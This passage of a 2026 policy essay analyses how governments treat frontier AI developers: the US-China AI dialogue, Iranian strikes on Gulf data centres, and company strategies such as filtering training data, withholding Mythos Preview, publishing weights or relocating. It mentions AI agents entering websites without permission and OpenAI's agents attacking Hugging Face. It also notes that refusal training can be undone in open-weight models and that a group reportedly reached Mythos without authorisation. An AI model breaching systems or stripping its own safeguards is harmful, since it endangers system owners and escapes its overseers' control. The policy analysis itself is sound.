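The United States and China announced their Super Intelligence Dialogue two days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each government's text, and the two are nearly identical except that the Chinese text uses the name "AI Dialogue". In both, the governments promise another exchange of views by or in November and a communication channel for incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that neither government said when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information they would share.

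Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Under that standard, an accident like the Medicare breach could require one government to warn the other. Triolo thinks both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Even a modest channel would affect companies, because each government would need their reports before it could warn the other.

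In November, Scott Bessent said that work had begun in the US-China AI dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. As of December 2026, no results from a November session are publicly known. The Cairo Review had predicted in June that the dialogue would help more with managing crises than with limiting AI. It expected Washington to refuse anything that looked like handing over technology, and Beijing to suspect that American safety proposals were meant to hold China back.

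### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Hosted AI models run in data centres, which states can attack. In early March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf. Amazon first said only that "objects" had caused a fire. It later said that drone strikes had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026). Banks, payment services and phone apps in the region stopped working.

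Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the attack was connected with the centres' role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", as translated in TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. The statement did not mention AI. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reports that the Guards called this retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear construction site, and that Bahrain had not confirmed the strike.

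Iran said it attacked Amazon's sites in revenge and because of the company's supposed help to the American military. The sites offered AI services among many others, so it would be wrong to call these attacks on AI companies. They have still affected AI plans. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and OpenAI had not signed its lease for a huge new data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. The attacks are one plausible reason for the delay, but OpenAI hasn't explained it. A developer that rents computers abroad can lose them in a war because of who owns them, whatever its own models do.

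### How far each state has gone

| Case | What the state used | Level | What makes it international |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Manus | Order to cancel a sale, reported exit bans | 3 | The buyer was foreign |
| China's travel approvals | Administrative orders to individuals | Closest to 3 | Meant to stop knowledge reaching other countries |
| EU information requests | Product law | 0 | Probably nothing, since the law treats all nationalities alike |
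| British testing | Agreements with developers | 1 | Dealings with Washington over access |
| Australia and OpenAI | Parliamentary hearing, government reviews | 0, close to 1 | A government complained about a foreign company |
| Iranian strikes on Amazon | Armed force | Outside the scale | An attack on a foreign company's property |

The UN briefing and the US-China dialogue aren't in the table because no state has yet used them to require anything of a company.

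In these cases, the United States and China went furthest with AI companies. Both used compulsion, and both were dealing with technology developed at home. The EU, Britain and Australia relied on published law, cooperation and embarrassment. P2 therefore holds outside the United States mostly in its weaker form, in which a state pays attention to a developer without compelling it. Governments that stop there may have deliberately chosen ordinary regulation. They may also lack alternatives, since Australia can't order OpenAI to do much beyond stop operating in Australia. The test will be whether the EU ever uses its power to recall a model and, if it does, whether it acts as a product regulator or a security agency.

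The evidence is thinnest for China. Officials gave almost no reasons for the Manus order, and most details of the travel restrictions come from anonymous sources. Foreign reports also tend to cover cases where a company did something Beijing disliked, and would miss a developer that changed its plans after a private conversation with an official. Compulsion could therefore be rare in China either because companies are mostly free or because they already know what officials want.

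## What a company can do to stay out

A company that turns down military work can still choose what to build, how to release it, where to put its headquarters and whom to serve. According to P3, none of these choices keeps a frontier developer from becoming a security matter. A company would refute P3 if it made one of these choices, stayed at the frontier, and got milder treatment than its competitors as a result.

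### Narrow models and filtered training data

If governments react to what a model can do, a company's simplest protection is to avoid giving its models dangerous abilities. It can build narrow models that do one kind of task, or remove dangerous material from a general model's training data.

Narrow models often attract little attention. In 2021 Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and no known government order has restricted it. But a narrow model can be dangerous in its own field. In April 2026 OpenAI limited access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World (2026). A company that builds only narrow models has left the frontier of general-purpose AI, and P3 already makes an exception for leaving.

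A company could avoid becoming an international security matter by filtering dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They listed terms from papers on dangerous biology, and their stricter filter removed every training document containing at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the total. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining documents. These models contained much less knowledge of dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

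Companies have used the method too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of an Anthropic test model. Its score on a four-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, which was already small. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies are very secretive about such work, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it is.

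Filtering training data is harder for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as how to make a particular virus more infectious. But a model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary programming material, because the skill overlaps heavily with repairing software. Removing only the hacking manuals would leave much of the skill intact, while removing enough code to weaken it would also make the model poor at programming. O'Brien's filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and details of known software flaws are public so that people can repair them.

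One experiment shows how closely hazardous and harmless cybersecurity knowledge are related. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) marked hazardous documents in training instead of deleting them. In biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge, but cybersecurity also required more than 4,000 documents from the field itself. Without them, the model tended to refuse harmless security questions.

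Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result" of its general skill with software. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts this and suspects that the company deliberately trained the model for such work. This is only a suspicion, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out. If it is correct, a developer could skip that training and end up with a model that is worse at hacking.

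The best evidence that a developer might separate the skills comes from Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes research with AE Studio. The researchers gave a model an extra group of neurons, called a module, for each dangerous subject. When the model trained on text about one of those subjects, only the matching module could learn from it, and the researchers could later delete that module. With four subjects, one training run produced 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules kept or deleted. Deleting the module for cybersecurity, one of the four subjects, worked about as well as never having trained the model on that data.

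However, the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The researchers measured how well it predicted text but did not test whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic has not used the method in Claude and acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Even a perfect filter might not end a government's interest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, although an attacker would find it expensive. A government that wanted the ability for its own defence could therefore ask the developer to restore it. Filtering out biology material may spare a company some conditions on its customers (level 2), but nobody has yet shown that filtering out hacking material would do even that for a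 leading model.

Safeguards can also bring a security agency in. When Anthropic wanted a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, it needed help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile. The company chose this involvement, which counts as level 1. Anthropic explains that the two tested the filter on invented prompts because the agency couldn't share classified information and the company had to protect its users' data.

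### Holding a model back

A developer can also build the dangerous ability but let only selected, trusted organisations use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine those exploits into complete attacks.

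The aim was to let defenders repair their software before other models caught up. If that worked, a government would have less to fear, and the company would have chosen the users itself. The early results were good. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, R&D World reports. Schools, hospitals and utilities outside the programme benefited less. Just Security expects many such organisations to move to services run by the few large companies that have access.

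On the day of the announcement, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Canada's central bank met its own lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on television that the government's precautions included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release", which the company had presented as its own decision.

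Limiting Mythos to a short list of users gave officials something specific to argue about. By the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of around 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP report based on The Wall Street Journal, says officials objected on security grounds and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without hindering the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that computing was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection didn't last, since Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

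Government officials already knew about the model before Anthropic publicly refused to sell it, so the refusal probably wasn't what alarmed them. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the bank meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". The refusal probably mattered more to everyone else, including foreign regulators, who as far as we know had received no such briefing.

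OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is roughly comparable to Mythos Preview. On AISI's hardest set of cyber tasks, it succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale, reserving only a special cyber version for approved partners, and no government is known to have summoned bankers over it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics draw a similar contrast. But Mythos Preview came first, so officials had already held their emergency meeting before GPT-5.5 was released.

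In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Researchers argued a lot about the delay, but no known government restriction followed, which suggests that withholding a model isn't alarming in itself. Officials seem to react when they believe a withheld model can do what its developer claims.

Secrecy would have been riskier for Anthropic than announcing Mythos. The Star reports that the company was soon investigating claims that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to the model without permission. If officials had first learned of Mythos from those claims, they would have had good reason to distrust the company.

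Project Glasswing did not spare Anthropic government attention or pressure over its customers, but it may have kept the government from issuing orders while it lasted. The government argued with Anthropic about Mythos Preview for two months without ordering it to do anything, then issued the export order three days after Fable 5 went on general sale. Any such protection is temporary, because a company can't recover the cost of a frontier model from a few dozen partners indefinitely.

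### Staying behind the frontier

A company could let others build the most capable models and sell something slightly older. Anthropic once did something like this when it held back a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won most of the early customers. Anthropic released Claude the following March and has competed for the lead since then.

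Staying behind is a bigger disadvantage than it used to be. R&D World cites a tracker that puts the median time between a leading developer's new frontier models at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a company four to seven months behind is two to four releases behind each of the leaders. It can still compete on price, as Chinese developers do.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on short cyber tasks and a model from November 2025 on simulated networks. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

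How much protection a lag gives depends on where the government draws its line. If the leading model's time horizon doubles every d months, a company that is L months behind has this fraction of the leader's horizon:

follower ÷ leader = 2^(−L/d)

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a company four months behind has about 55 per cent of the leader's horizon, and one seven months behind has about 36 per cent. Suppose the leader can now handle cyber tasks that take an expert 10 hours, and a government restricts any model that reaches 20 hours.

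| Months from now | Leader | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 4.7 | **20 hours** | 11.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 8.7 | 36.1 hours | **20 hours** | 12.8 hours |
| 11.7 | 56.2 hours | 31.1 hours | **20 hours** |

With this fixed line, a company that is six months behind the leader, for example, crosses it six months later. The company gains only time, though it may learn something from watching how the government treats the leader.

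The government could instead restrict only models with at least three-quarters of the leader's horizon. Neither follower would ever cross that threshold, as long as the lag and the doubling time stay the same. At month 11.7 the threshold is about 42 hours, and the company four months behind has reached 31. Its model can do far more than the one that alarmed the government at the start, but the government does not restrict it.

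A moving line leaves a company less room if progress slows. If the leader's horizon doubles every eight months, a company four months behind has 71 per cent of that horizon and is nearly at the line. The lag has also been shrinking, which has the same effect.

The US definition of a covered frontier model appears to move with the frontier, because one requirement, Axios reports, is "state-of-the-art capabilities". But the score that agencies set on their classified test could be a fixed number. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says officials will share the threshold only with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If a model has to meet every part of the reported definition, a company that stays behind the frontier avoids review even after its model passes the score that once made the leading model subject to review.

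A moving threshold makes sense if defenders use the best models to repair their systems before weaker models catch up, a lag that UK AISI describes as preparation time. Such a threshold makes less sense for a hospital that can't patch its old machines in four months.

Staying behind the frontier can therefore keep a company free of American conditions under the present framework (level 2). It offers little protection against a government that distrusts the company's home state. DeepSeek trails the American leaders, yet the US Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked it on government devices, and a bill in Congress would bar it from all federal agencies, according to R&D World. A company that stays behind is also not a counterexample to P3, which concerns companies that stay at the frontier.

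### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the power to cut off access to the model, so no government can order it to do so. Customers abroad no longer depend on the goodwill of the developer or its home government. Open weights also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

In the United States, publishing also has a legal advantage for now, because the review framework reportedly leaves out open models. But publishing hasn't brought their developers much influence. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely excluded smaller and open-source companies when it previewed the framework's text, and that more than 25 organisations have asked the White House to publish it.

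Publishing a model's weights does not keep it from becoming a security matter, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows. British and American testers examined it before its weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32 per cent on a test of exploit-writing, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. It trailed the leading American models on that test and on a simulated company network, though the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, and they did not stop it from attempting attacks.

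TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. A law-abiding company will follow the licence, but a criminal who has downloaded the file can ignore it. UK AISI points out that the developer can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warned that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear, and advised users to set explicit limits. Once the model is published, only its users can act on that advice.

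Once a company publishes a model's weights, no government can set conditions on who uses that model by giving orders to the company. Governments can still take notice, and CAISI had already evaluated an earlier Moonshot model in late 2025. They can also restrict the model's use at home or, as with encryption, put pressure on the people who made it.

Publishing weights also hasn't yet been tested as a way to stay out with a frontier model. Closed models have always been the most capable on AISI's tests, so the American exemption for open models may exist because they lag, not because they are open. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the exemption will become harder to defend as open models approach closed ones. If a company published the world's best hacking model and governments left it alone, that would be strong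 evidence against P3, but governments seem more likely to try to stop the release.

### Moving to a neutral country

If the problem is a powerful home government, a company could move to a country with few enemies. A Swiss developer would not be subject to an order like the one Anthropic received in June, and customers in Asia or Africa might trust the Swiss government more than the American or Chinese government. At best, the company's new government would be interested mainly in tax revenue rather than in winning a technological race.

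But a frontier developer needs things it can't take with it or buy in Switzerland:

- **Chips.** American companies design most of the advanced AI chips. US export rules also claim authority over many foreign products made with American technology. The abandoned weights rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to Switzerland, which was not on its list of close allies.
- **Cloud computing.** The United States and China control most of the computing power for frontier AI, so a company that rents machines on that scale will probably rent them from a firm that answers to one of the two.
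- **Staff.** Governments can restrict their own citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping China make advanced chips without a licence, wherever they worked.
- **Investors.** Few countries have investors who can supply tens of billions of dollars, and the American government restricts some investments in foreign AI.

The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, shows how this works for a firm outside the United States and China. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not allow ASML to ship those machines to China. The machines contain American parts, so the United States could have restricted the sales under its own rules if the Dutch had refused. After Manus moved to Singapore, China used a different form of leverage, the ties that the company's founders and technology still had to China.

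Neutrality can also attract intelligence services. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it because it was Swiss. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company and had it sell machines whose messages they could read. Journalists revealed the arrangement in 2020. A frontier developer that much of the world trusted as neutral would be just as attractive to intelligence services, and its customers would know what happened with Crypto AG.

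Moving to another country could protect a company from sudden orders by its former home government, but only from orders that depend on its legal residence. The new host government has similar powers and may be less able to resist foreign pressure than the old one. No frontier developer has tried moving, so P3 has not really been tested.

### Declaring neutrality

A company can stay where it is and promise to treat all sides alike. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, under which governments would agree not to launch cyberattacks on civilians, companies or critical infrastructure. He wanted an independent body to investigate attacks and identify who was behind them. He also wanted technology companies to act as a neutral "digital Switzerland" that would help customers everywhere defend themselves and refuse to help any government attack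 them.

Governments never negotiated the treaty. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they made similar promises themselves. Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first signatories. The accord didn't stop its members from selling to armed forces, and Microsoft kept doing a great deal of business with the Pentagon.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these promises. Hours before it began, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian computers and warned the Ukrainian government. It later helped move government data to data centres abroad, suspended new sales in Russia, and put the value of its support for Ukraine at more than $400 million. A promise to defend every victim stops being neutral when one country attacks another. Microsoft could say it was defending a customer under attack,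 as it had promised to do for everyone, but a Russian general would have seen it as helping the enemy.

SpaceX had made no such promise about Starlink, its satellite internet service. It turned Starlink on over Ukraine within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister, and soldiers came to depend on it for communications and drones. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. The next month a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets. By June 2023 the Pentagon was paying for Starlink in Ukraine under contract.

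Musk's company affected the war when it provided the service and again when it refused to extend it. A frontier developer could face the same choice if two of its customers went to war and one asked for help finding flaws in the other's networks. Refusing to help either side would favour the side that had a good model of its own.

Declaring neutrality may still help a company in peacetime. If it has publicly promised not to help with attacks, it can more easily refuse requests for such help, and its foreign customers can hold it to that promise. But the declaration doesn't prevent any of the five levels of state involvement, because no government has agreed to respect it.

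### Refusing customers by nationality

The opposite approach is to take a side early and act on the government's concerns before the government has to. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by entities from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The rule applied wherever the customer operated, so a Chinese firm could no longer get Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic said such firms could face legal pressure to share data with intelligence services and might use Claude to help develop competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

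The argument for self-imposed conditions is that they give a government less reason to impose the same ones. The company can also write a narrower rule than the government would. For example, Anthropic's rule excluded a Chinese-owned company but not a Chinese engineer at a French bank, whom the June order excluded.

That order is also the best evidence against the strategy. Anthropic was ordered to deny its models to every foreigner nine months after it adopted one of the strictest customer policies in the industry. The policy hadn't kept out spies either. Customers who lie about their identity won't disclose who owns them, and Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in the same month the policy took effect.

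A ban by nationality can even make international involvement more likely. Beijing can infer from it that the company regards Chinese firms as a danger, and Chinese customers gain a reason to buy from Chinese developers. A company may have good reasons to accept these effects, but it has then taken a side. At most, the ban makes level 2 less necessary at home, and it didn't prevent level 2 in Anthropic's case.

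### Auditors and oversight by several states

A company could instead invite outsiders to check it. Auditors might reassure a government that would otherwise investigate the company itself, and checks by a group of governments might reassure countries that don't trust the company's home government. Frontier developers promised under the September accord to use outside auditors, but those auditors report to the companies' boards, and governments have promised nothing in return.

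In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined its equipment for flaws. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official supervised the work. This kept Huawei in the British market for years while other countries were shutting it out. In July 2020 Britain banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks and told operators to remove the rest by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, and British experts said they could no longer be confident about its products. The inspections delayed Huawei's exclusion but couldn't protect it from the effects of another government's sanctions.

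Oversight by several states is rarer. The nearest arrangement for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods, according to UK AISI. The network sets out good practice but can't clear a model for release or overrule a government that wants to block it. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, which shows that two governments can work together on a single model, although neither was its home government.

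SWIFT has been under such oversight for decades. The central banks of the main Western economies and Japan supervise it jointly, with Belgium's in the lead. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU passed a law that required it to. The United States had wanted this but needed European governments to act. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, under the threat of American sanctions and against the EU's wishes. Shared oversight had made it harder for one state to give SWIFT orders, but it did not protect SWIFT from a state willing to threaten sanctions.

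Someone who accepts P3 can argue that oversight changes how the state is involved, but not whether it is involved. Security officials still study the company's models, and a government can still stop a release, but now the company has invited them in. If it invites several governments, it may turn a domestic security matter into an international one. On this view, auditing a frontier developer is like sending weapons inspectors to a nuclear plant, and inspections don't make the plant an ordinary business.

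The company can reply that the form of state involvement matters to it and its customers, just as an annual tax audit differs from the seizure of a factory. In June Anthropic had perhaps ninety minutes to obey a letter that gave no detailed reasons and covered all foreigners without distinction. Under a treaty or a published procedure, it might have had a week to answer specific evidence, and allied governments might have had a say before their hospitals lost the model. Nuclear plant operators accept inspections because inspection lets them sell electricity.

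The reply is persuasive about compulsion and conditions, which good procedures could make rarer and more predictable. It doesn't work for notice, since oversight consists of notice. So P3 still holds after this choice if "security matter" means level 1, but the choice could weaken P3 if the phrase means level 3. A company can't bring about that second result alone, because it can admit auditors from any number of countries, but only governments can bind themselves to accept the auditors' findings.
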